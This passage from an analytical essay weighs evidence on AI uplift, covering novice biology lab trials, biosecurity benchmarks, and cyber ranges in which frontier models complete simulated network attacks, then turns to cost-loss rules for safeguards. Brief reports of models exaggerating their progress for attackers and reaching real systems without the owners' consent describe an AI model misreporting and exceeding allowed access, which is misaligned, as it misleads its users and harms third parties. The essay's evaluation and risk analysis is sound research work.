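| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
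| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew most about the work, overestimated the novices most. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but it is a reason to be cautious about experts' estimates of how quickly beginners learn, including those in SecureBio's table.

### Whether participants used the models well

A poor result could mean that the models lacked the necessary knowledge, or that novices couldn't get it from them. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image. Those who used models more were not significantly more likely to grow cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models were helping them less, while people without them increasingly believed that a model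 would have helped.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. An expert can discard bad advice and use the rest, so the same model might help an expert more. Training or easier-to-use tools could help novices get more from the models.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its internal studies show that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The institute gives no success rates for these studies, and more determined people may both use the model more and work harder at the task. The studies are weaker evidence than a published randomised trial, but they are a reason not to treat Active Site's result as conclusive.

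### Bad advice before the hands-on step

Researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out where participants had failed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) looks closely at the DNA task. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose their materials and a method. They could do this entirely on a computer, where one would expect a model to be most useful.

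Sixty people in the group with models requested materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 of them had a plan that could have worked. In their last attempt, 27 used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen the correct materials, though many of the 56 had requested a mixture of right and wrong ones. Because only 12 went on to complete the task, that count made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

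The success rate at the hands-on step is 41% with 29 workable plans, but would be 21% with 56. Bad advice from the models therefore explains part of the failure that an assessor might have blamed on poor manual skill. Hong and colleagues also noticed that models often gave wrong answers in this task, but their count did not show how many people had acted on a faulty plan.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans caution that nobody can know whether the people with faulty plans would have failed anyway. People who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so 41% is the highest the success rate could plausibly be. If the other 31 people had received correct advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task instead of 12. At half that rate, the total would have been about 18.

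Better planning advice for this task would have had a limited effect on the main result. Only 14 people with models produced the virus, so even if everyone in the group had assembled the DNA, at most 14 of the 77 (18%) could have completed all three core tasks, compared with the actual 5%. The limit might have been higher if people had used the time saved on DNA assembly to work on the virus task.

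The SecureBio and RAND team found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The team thinks a new trial could find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but it is based on the quality of the models' advice, and better advice may not get every novice through the hands-on step.

### Larger gains on paper and on screen

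Studies in which participants do no laboratory work have found much larger effects. UK AISI found that using a model increased the odds of writing a feasible protocol 4.7-fold. If 20% of people could write one using only the internet, that increase would mean 54% could with a model. The institute scored the protocols against a checklist, which it validated by trying some of them in a laboratory.

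Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of questions and computer tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes without. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks. Overall, novices were about four times as accurate with models as without them. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no models, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to experts.

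The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so even at a computer, novices failed to get the most from them. Most participants said safeguards caused them little difficulty. The study has weaknesses. For example, few people answered the written questions, and a few participants found some of the questions online.

Anthropic's 2025 novice trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in planning how to obtain a biological weapon, and the results contributed to the stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier uplift studies sometimes had only eight to ten participants. In 2026, Anthropic reported a larger test of PhD-level biologists in the system card (safety test report) for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with models wrote significantly better plans than those with only the internet, but no plan was judged fully viable.

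A smaller laboratory study led by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025), also tried to separate skill from knowledge. Ten novices attempted a procedure lasting several days. The results leaned towards a benefit from models but were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so small a sample.

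| Study | Who took part | What they did | Result with models, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Non-experts | Wrote a protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible one (2.8–7.9) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Answered questions and did computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63–6.87) |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 PhD-level biologists | Wrote plans | Average score of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 |
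| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Carried out a laboratory procedure | A possible benefit, not significant |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Attempted three core laboratory tasks | 0.79 times as likely to complete them (0.24–2.62) |

The measures differ, so the fall from about four to below one is not a precise estimate of how much of the models' help is lost in the laboratory. Still, it is fairly clear that models helped a great deal when the result was text and much less when people had to make something work.

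### Why a benchmark score is a poor guide to risk

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) focuses on what biosecurity tests of AI models measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years in and around biodefence, has reviewed hundreds of papers on this gap.

The trial shows how wide that gap can be. Before it began, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet novices who could use o3 and other leading models completed the core tasks no more often than people with a search engine. Experts write most such questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A novice first has to notice that something has gone wrong and then work out which details matter.

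Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. The research group Epoch AI reviewed eight AI developers and found that scores on publicly described biology benchmarks had quickly approached the maximum. Almost all of these tests left out many of the complications of real work, so it was hard to tell how much risk a high score implied. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, also found that many tasks no longer provide useful information. Recent gains were concentrated in the harder tasks, which experts think are more relevant to real risks. An average over all the tasks could therefore hide an important improvement on the few that are still informative.

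Newer tests are designed to be closer to everyday laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI used raw data because charts and images chosen for papers may be less ambiguous than the failed experiments and conflicting results scientists face every day.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), another new test, examines something closer to expert judgement. AI agents received a real laboratory's records up to a particular moment and had to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint could show that they had the necessary knowledge, which suggests they struggled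 to decide what was important. Since the criteria reflect what the laboratory decided, an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible choice.

These results fit SecureBio's distinction between basic skill and expert judgement. A model that can explain a failed experiment may help a novice with common problems but be much less reliable when nobody knows what to try next. LabBench's 20 tasks come from drug discovery and genomics, so they provide little evidence of how often an attacker would need expert judgement.

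### Machines that do the hands-on work

An attacker might also get around a lack of hands-on skill by having machines do the work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents could coordinate specialised biological software and automated laboratories, making dangerous capabilities accessible to more people. In the four-step pathway, this would be like finding a second way past the hardest step, because the novice would need less hands-on skill.

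Developers have started to test for this. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which an outside company measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself, using harmless organisms as stand-ins. A simulation can leave out mechanical faults and other surprises, and an attacker would still need access to suitable machines. But trials of novices working by hand will become less informative if automated laboratories become cheap and easy to use.

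### What the three positions can conclude

The trial supports the claim that expert-level answers don't give a novice expert-level results. People who count only complete pathways can fairly cite it against treating a high biology score as proof of danger. It gives much weaker support to the strict version of their view, because a lack of experience doesn't stop everyone. Nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, five of them without models. At the same rate, about 59 of 1,000 similar novices would succeed in the same conditions, but they would still need a fully stocked laboratory, which the trial provided.

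People who want to count raw capability can point to the reanalysis. Many participants failed because of mistakes that a tester could have found at a computer, and newer models no longer make several of them. Testing whether a model makes such mistakes can therefore give an early sign that the laboratory results may change. It can't show how much they will change, and the trial gives no reason to assume that every improvement on a biology benchmark will make novices more dangerous.

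The evidence fits the bottleneck position best, but it also shows how easily assessors can pick the wrong bottleneck. An assessor who saw 56 good plans and 12 successes would have concentrated on manual skill. In the corrected figures, 29 of 60 people got past the planning step and 12 of those 29 got past the hands-on step, so the two obstacles were similar in size. Future trials should record results at both steps, including what people did as well as what they asked for.

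The trial also informs risk models such as Righetti's, which starts from a hypothetical 10-point rise in the share of students who can do demanding laboratory work. For the three core tasks and the AI models of mid-2025, the upper end of the trial's interval is 7 points. A new trial could find a different figure. Forecasters who saw the results expected 7% of people with AI models to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030, though they had badly misjudged the first trial.

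A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), recommends running such trials about twice a year and using faster benchmarks in between. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing a leading biology benchmark, but it took four people more than a year. Four leading models came out while it was running. A company deciding whether to release a model within weeks can't wait for a new trial, so it has to rely on older ones and on tests of the model itself.

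### Steps outside the laboratory

None of these studies tests intent. The trial's participants were paid volunteers doing safe work under supervision. Their results can help estimate how many people could succeed if they tried, but not how many would want to cause harm or whether a model would encourage more people to try. An attacker may be more persistent than a volunteer and could spend more than 156 hours on the work. But fear of being caught might make an attacker slower and less willing to ask for help.

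The evidence also doesn't show whether novices could acquire the equipment and materials they would need. Active Site supplied both, and its participants didn't have to set up a laboratory. Anthropic's novice trials covered acquisition only as a planning exercise, so they don't show whether a supplier would have refused the order. Hong and colleagues also simplified some tasks and kept them separate, so even the people who completed all three had not carried out a whole project.

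The trials also leave out testing and release, the last steps in Peppin and colleagues' chain, because no responsible researcher could ask volunteers to attempt them. Assessors have to judge those steps from history and expert opinion, which provide much less evidence.

Both laboratory trials involved novices. METR notes that a trial with teams of experts would be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. It would also need stricter oversight. The lack of expert trials is an important gap if AI helps competent actors more than novices, as Denmark's biosecurity centre found.

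Forecasters have tried to estimate how much a change in laboratory skill would matter once all the other steps are included. Parry and colleagues asked them for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from an accident or an attack, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's results, the median forecaster lowered this estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. For a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, the median estimate was 0.7%. In their judgement, a fivefold gain in the laboratory would only roughly double the risk of an outbreak.

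## Evidence from cybersecurity on whether models can complete a whole attack

Researchers can build a company network on their own computers and let a model attack it from beginning to end, whereas they can't ask volunteers to carry out the last steps of a biological attack. Such tests can help show how well a model's skill at single hacking tasks predicts its success at a whole attack, which is disputed. If single tasks are a good guide, assessors can rely on quick, cheap tests of them. If not, scores on those tests could overstate or understate a model's ability to get through a whole network.

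### Why a puzzle doesn't test a chain of steps

Many tests of hacking ability are capture-the-flag puzzles. The tester hides a short piece of text, called a flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve it. The tester has already done some of an attacker's work by choosing the target, making sure it has a weakness and providing an unmistakable sign of success.

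A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines in which the model gets only a goal, such as taking control of a particular machine. It has to decide which machines to try, use what it gains on one to reach the next, and recover when an approach fails. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that even expert-level puzzles test skills in isolation, whereas real attacks link dozens of steps across many machines and can take human experts weeks.

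A puzzle can also leave out weaknesses that come only from how a system is put together. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes tests by the security firm XBOW, which points out that many flaws come from settings or from interactions between components that are each secure. XBOW rated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview good or excellent at finding flaws, but only fair or mediocre on some tasks that needed judgement. On one of those tasks, XBOW called the model's answers technically right but practically wrong.

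### The Last Ones

AISI's first widely reported range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and the builders planted a route for it to find.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten runs. It averaged 22 steps across the ten runs, so the seven unfinished runs must have averaged about 18, a little over halfway. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

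AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI received later, finished six of ten runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three of ten. With samples this small, a gap at least as large as the one between three and six successes would occur by chance more than a third of the time, even if the two models were equally good. Better evidence that the newer version had improved comes from a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The newer version completed it in three of ten runs, and no model had completed it before.

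The earlier version failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so the test provided little information about its ability to attack industrial equipment. An assessor who saw only the result might have picked the wrong bottleneck and concluded that the model was bad at industrial attacks.

The April results also show how badly a puzzle score can predict a range result. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles. If each of the 32 steps had been as hard as one of those puzzles and a single failure had ended the run, the model would have finished 0.73³² of its runs, or about one in 24,000, but it finished three in ten. Most of the steps were presumably easier than an expert puzzle, but being able to retry probably helped too. With three independent attempts at each step, a model that succeeds on 73% of attempts would pass each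 step 98% of the time and finish about 53% of its runs.

Small differences in reliability also add up over a long chain. If one failure ends a run, a model needs a 96.3% chance of passing each of the 32 steps to finish 30% of runs, and a 98.4% chance to finish 60%. An assessor testing single steps would need many hundreds of trials to distinguish those two rates reliably, even though the higher one doubles the number of completed attacks.

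### The same models on single tasks and whole attacks

The most direct evidence on the disputed point comes from testers who gave the same model both single tasks and full attack scenarios. AISI has a set of self-contained tasks, the longest of which would take an expert 12 hours. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares results on single tasks with results on scenarios that require a full attack, including planning and recovering from failures.

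| Model | Single tasks | Whole attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Solved five of AISI's six longest tasks every time | Finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Solved all six every time | Finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs (newer version) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved 20 of Irregular's 22 tasks at least once | Succeeded in 59% of attempts at Irregular's scenarios |

In every row, the model did better on the single tasks, but the size of the gap is hard to judge. The Last Ones would take an expert much longer than any of AISI's single tasks, so some of the difference may be due to length rather than the need to link steps. Solving a task at least once is also an easier standard than Irregular's average success rate. But AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens for each single task and up to 100 million for a range, so the models did worse on the range despite having many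 more tokens available.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) similarly reports that Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on Cybench and on CyberGym, another set of hacking tasks, but completed only 29% of Irregular's scenarios. In an earlier assessment of GPT-5.5, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that the model could find flaws and write working attacks but struggled to make decisions, which Axios called the hardest part of hacking.

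Single-task scores were more useful for predicting which model would perform better. GPT-6 Astra outperformed the older GPT-5.6 Sol on all of Irregular's tests, and its success rate on whole attacks was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. An assessor could reasonably expect a model that is much better at single tasks to complete more attacks. As with biology benchmarks, single-task scores stop being useful for this prediction when they are almost perfect.

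### Zero Energy

After The Last Ones, AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on cyber defence. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research and took five months to design, build and secure. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the US security company SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its security design.

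The builders followed many of the practices that experts recommend and didn't deliberately leave a route for attackers. The models' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, which the builders had separated from the corporate and management parts.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the numbers of runs.

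| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models as Critical for cybersecurity.

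Twelve successes in a row don't prove that a model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have such a streak about 5% of the time. The figure for GPT-6 Astra covers only completed runs, so it may be too high if the model was doing badly in the others. But no plausible correction would bring either model's rate down to that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A score of zero doesn't show how close the model came to succeeding. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been far off, or a single step may have stopped it. It was already completing more than a quarter of Irregular's scenarios, which suggests that the second explanation is possible.

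### Routes that nobody had planted

Zero Energy had no planted attack path, so an assessor who counted only the paths its builders had deliberately created would have counted none. Specialists had tried to close off the network, but the models still found ways through. In The Last Ones, by contrast, a model that finished had followed a path the designers already knew.

This is the best evidence so far for the argument from unlisted pathways, because it shows that a model can find paths its assessors didn't build in. The assessors' list may therefore become less complete as models improve. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which it hadn't seen in its earlier ranges.

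The result also suggests that a whole attack is not always harder than its parts. GPT-6 Astra completed Zero Energy every time it finished a run. In another set of Irregular's tests, which involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, it succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones, 39% of hard ones and none at the highest level.

One likely explanation is that a puzzle usually requires the model to defeat a particular target, whereas a network offers a choice of targets. Suppose a network has ten possible routes and a model has a 30% chance of succeeding on each. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one route works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Having to complete every step makes an attack harder than a single task, but being able to choose a route makes it easier, and tests of single tasks don't measure either effect.

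AISI saw something similar when it tested its own research platform, a working system. A model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' data. The search cost less than £150. AISI said its engineers could follow the route but that routine review would probably not have found it. Testers working alongside AI also found the problem, which AISI has since fixed. The case involved only one platform, and AISI had authorised the attempt, but it suggests that unlisted paths are not peculiar to simulated networks.

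### Conditions that favoured the models

The Zero Energy result depends on several conditions that a real attacker might not enjoy.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which was the right choice for measuring what they can do, but an ordinary customer would face refusals and monitoring. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to trick its models into giving disallowed cyber help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. So the more capable model is also harder to misuse. About one request in 12 still got through, but a long attack would need the model to keep cooperating for many hours without OpenAI noticing. Someone who stole the model could avoid both the refusals and the monitoring.

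The network also had no security team or AI system to investigate alarms, only automated security software. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted more than 15 hours. A company's security team might have ended the attack by taking a single alarm seriously in that time, but the tests can't show how often this would have happened.

The third condition was an error in the network's setup that let the models reach protected internal services directly, although the design required them to break into the outward-facing machines first. They still had no login details, but they could skip part of the intended attack. Without the error, they might have found another way in, so AISI's results don't establish whether either model could have beaten the network as designed.

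Zero Energy's error can also support the argument about unlisted pathways. Specialists spent five months on the network and a government agency reviewed its design, yet it still contained an unintended opening. Companies with fewer specialists and older systems probably have more such openings. This is a reason to expect that real networks contain routes missing from their owners' records, but it doesn't measure how often a model would find and use them.

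Zero Energy also differed from a normal company in smaller ways. One Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and used no cloud services, and no real people worked on it. It isn't obvious whether these differences made the test easier or harder overall. Real companies have cloud security tools that Zero Energy lacked, but they also have staff an attacker can deceive and old, forgotten equipment.

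The models' goal, gaining administrative control, was also narrow. This is a late step in many attacks, but it isn't the harm itself. A thief still has to take something valuable and profit from it, and a saboteur has to do damage the victim can't quickly repair. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports AISI's warning that the test can't show whether the models could avoid detection, stay hidden for a long time or cause damage on a real network.

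AISI regards the results as a lower bound, because a larger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the model could improve them. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is an important omission because most people would use them that way. A model that needs help with two decisions in an attack would fail alone but might be very useful to a criminal who can make those decisions.

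AISI has said it plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to its ranges. Results from those defended ranges would be much better evidence about attacks on well-defended organisations than further successes on an unmonitored network.

### AI-assisted attacks on real networks

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, and only a few of the attempts succeeded. Claude did most of the work, while people made the main decisions. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes exaggerated what it had achieved, so the attackers had to check its claims. No model could finish The Last Ones alone at the time, but Claude could carry out much of a real attack with people directing it. Tests of unaided models can therefore understate the danger.

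In the summer of 2026, models reached real systems without a human attacker. OpenAI models got into Hugging Face's systems, and models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Most of these cases involved basic methods. The incidents are evidence that a model can get into a system whose owner never agreed to be part of a test, but not that it can beat a strong defence.

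Attack numbers took longer to change. In June, sceptics quoted by Epoch AI pointed out that no catastrophe had followed OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5, which was roughly as good as Mythos Preview on many cyber tests. In September, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but officials had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, though experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the surge in known flaws, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

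Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used AI agents. Attackers reportedly used one such tool against the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups are using it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

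The two November statements don't necessarily contradict each other. Criminals who used to attack by hand may have switched to AI, which would increase the number of AI-assisted attacks by more than the total. The agency may also have learned more between the two statements. It has not published a count that would distinguish these explanations, and any count would miss attacks that nobody noticed.

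The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses involved in the attacks were new and that the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker couldn't already get. The changes were in speed, thoroughness and cost. The agents also tend to set off alarms, and the NCSC thinks good basic security would prevent nearly everything it has seen. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

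In the risk formula, these attacks mostly increase the number of attempts. An assessor measuring marginal risk would have to count the extra attempts and the victims whom nobody previously had time to attack. The assessor would miss both by asking only whether AI had made a new kind of attack possible.

The most impressive test results and the actual harm also involve different models and targets. Much of the activity the NCSC describes relies on cheap, freely available models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones, and the attackers go after known weaknesses in poorly defended organisations. Zero Energy was a hardened network, and it took OpenAI's most advanced models to get through it. AISI's result therefore doesn't explain the attacks that organisations were reporting in November, nor are those attacks evidence that criminals could repeat it.

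### Flaws found and flaws fixed

How much harm a capability leads to also depends on how defenders use it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure important software, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

Epoch AI counted serious flaws found at 21 notable organisations that used Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI doesn't attribute the whole increase to a better model, because the organisations were also spending far more on looking for flaws. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, which other AI tools had already checked thoroughly, and raised four false alarms.

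Finding a flaw is a separate skill from exploiting it, and an attacker needs both. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but was less sure how much it had improved at finding them. Two Glasswing partners reported that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

Fixing flaws is slower than finding them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws that AI has found through the programme. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been sent to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of these 5,083 flaws were marked as fixed.

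The ledger is good evidence that AI can find flaws faster than people can process them, but poor evidence about harm, because an entry doesn't show that anyone has attacked the flaw or that an attacker could reach it. Maintainers may have been working on a fix, or may have finished one that nobody had yet recorded. A reported flaw may also turn out to be less serious than it seemed.

A low rate of exploitation isn't entirely reassuring when there are so many flaws. Attackers have used about 1% of the published flaws that AI has discovered. If they eventually used the same share of the 4,866 flaws, that would be about 49, and one flaw in a popular program can expose thousands of organisations. The number could be much lower, because attackers would have to find most of these flaws themselves before a fix came out. It could also be higher if they have models as good at finding flaws as the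 one Anthropic's partners used.

So the ledger doesn't settle whether the programme has made people safer. Once a flaw is fixed, attackers can no longer use it as a step in an attack on an updated system. Until it is fixed, the flaw is as usable as it was before the model found it, and defenders keep their advantage only while attackers can't make the same discovery, a period the ledger can't measure.

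### How soon attackers might catch up

Based on the events of 2026, a rough guess at the delay is five months. Mythos Preview completed an attack on a small, weakly defended network in April, and the marked rise in attacks on poorly defended organisations that the NCSC reported began in September. This timing is consistent with AISI's finding, which Chen says the NCSC cites, that open models are usually four to six months behind the most advanced ones.

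This is only one case, however, and the match may be a coincidence. The attackers' tools combine a model with software that security professionals wrote for authorised testing, and improvements in that software could explain some of the rise. The 2025 espionage campaign also showed that older models could do much of this work with a person in charge.

If the delay is similar for Zero Energy, freely available models will be able to do something comparable in the first half of 2027. The NCSC also expects open models to have similar abilities by 2027 and notes that users may be able to remove their safeguards. Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the latest models could already break into some British organisations' networks, and probably would, given the standard of security the agency usually sees. This is an expert judgement based partly on a simulated network.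 NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) treats the advance as a change in the risk for every organisation, although no one has yet documented a criminal using a model to repeat what the Astra models did in the test.

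## The costs of acting too early and too late

Two people could agree on all the evidence about AI hacking and still disagree about whether the NCSC was right to call for a response so early. One might want proof that a real attacker can complete the pathway before anyone pays for stronger defences, while the other might want those defences in place unless someone proves that no attacker can. Much of their disagreement is about how likely a harm has to be before it is worth acting, which depends on how bad it would be to act too early or too late.

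### When acting is worth its cost

Weather forecasters have a standard way to work this out. Someone who takes a precaution pays its cost, C, whether or not the bad weather comes. Someone who does nothing loses nothing if the weather stays fine but suffers a loss, L, if it doesn't. If the chance of bad weather is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, so the precaution is worth taking when

p > C / L

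This is the cost-loss rule. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on AI weather forecasting, credits it to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977) and points out that people with different costs and losses will act on different forecasts. Some should act on a small chance of a severe event, and others only when the chance is high.

Suppose stronger safeguards for an AI model would cost $1 million and prevent a loss of $1 billion. The developer should add them if the chance of that loss is above 1 in 1,000. Waiting until the loss is more likely than not makes sense only if the safeguards cost at least half as much as the loss.

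Safeguards seldom work perfectly. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) adapts the rule to precautions that remove only part of the loss. They are justified when p > C / (L + C − M), where M is the total cost if the harm happens anyway, including the cost of the precaution. If the safeguards halve the loss, M is 500 + 1 = 501, and the threshold is 1 / (1,000 + 1 − 501), or 1 in 500. That is twice the threshold for safeguards that prevent the whole loss.

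Assessors may also know the chance only to within a factor of ten. Suppose the true chance is equally likely to be a tenth of their best estimate, equal to it, or ten times as large. The average of these is 3.7 times the best estimate, so they should act once the best estimate passes 1 in 3,700.

| How well the safeguards work | Chance known exactly | Chance known within a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
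| They prevent the whole loss | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,700 |
| They prevent half of it | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,850 |

Uncertainty lowers the threshold here because an underestimate can be wrong by much more than an overestimate. This holds only if the assessors' best estimate is a middle value. If they have already averaged over the possibilities, the threshold stays at 1 in 1,000. If fear has pushed their estimates up, the threshold should be higher.

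Under this rule, the probability of loss needed to justify a response also depends on what the response costs. Extra monitoring that cost 0.1 and prevented the whole loss would be worthwhile at a chance of 1 in 10,000, while withdrawing a model at a cost of 50 would require a chance of 1 in 20. People who disagree about whether the evidence justifies acting may have different actions in mind.

I don't think the rule helps much when the possible loss is enormous, though, and I'd be wary of anyone who relies on it in such cases. If the loss is a billion, the rule would justify spending 1 to prevent it even at a probability of one in a billion, which nobody can distinguish from one in a trillion.

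 The cost of acting can be very large as well, for instance if restrictions delay a vaccine.

### Waiting for better evidence

An assessor who is unsure can wait for another study. Suppose the chance of harm over the next two years is either 1% or zero, with equal probability, and a study would show which. Adding safeguards now costs 1. Waiting saves 0.5 on average, because half the time the study will show that they aren't needed. Without safeguards, the expected loss over the two years is 0.5% of 1,000, or 5, which is about 0.21 a month if the risk is spread evenly. Waiting is worthwhile only if the study takes less than about two and a half months. Participants in Active Site's laboratory trial worked from June to August 2025, but the results came out only in 2026. Even a six-month wait would add about 1.25 in expected losses to save 0.5.

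This calculation leaves out the time that most safeguards take to build. If a bottleneck will disappear in six months and the safeguards take nine months to build, a developer who starts today leaves people unprotected for three months, while one who waits for a complete pathway leaves them unprotected for nine. To avoid any gap, the developer would have had to start three months ago, when a step was still missing.

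This is a strong argument against waiting for a complete pathway, but only if models are likely to overcome the bottleneck soon. If the bottleneck lasts ten years, early safeguards will be a burden for all that time, and they may not suit the models that eventually overcome it.

A crude safeguard can also be ready long before a precise one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Smaller AI systems called classifiers detected these questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic expected many false alarms but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Making the classifiers more precise first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

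In August, Anthropic retrained the classifiers, which reduced the number of diverted biology questions by about 85% in its tests, so most of the questions it had blocked at launch were ones it later considered safe to answer. If the more precise version had been ready at launch, users would have had the same model with far fewer false alarms. Starting work on safeguards early can therefore reduce the drawbacks of caution as well as the danger.

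### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters and withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with two models in June. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses these options. People can copy the weights, share them and run them on private, unmonitored machines. They can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and they can keep using old copies after the developer releases a safer version.

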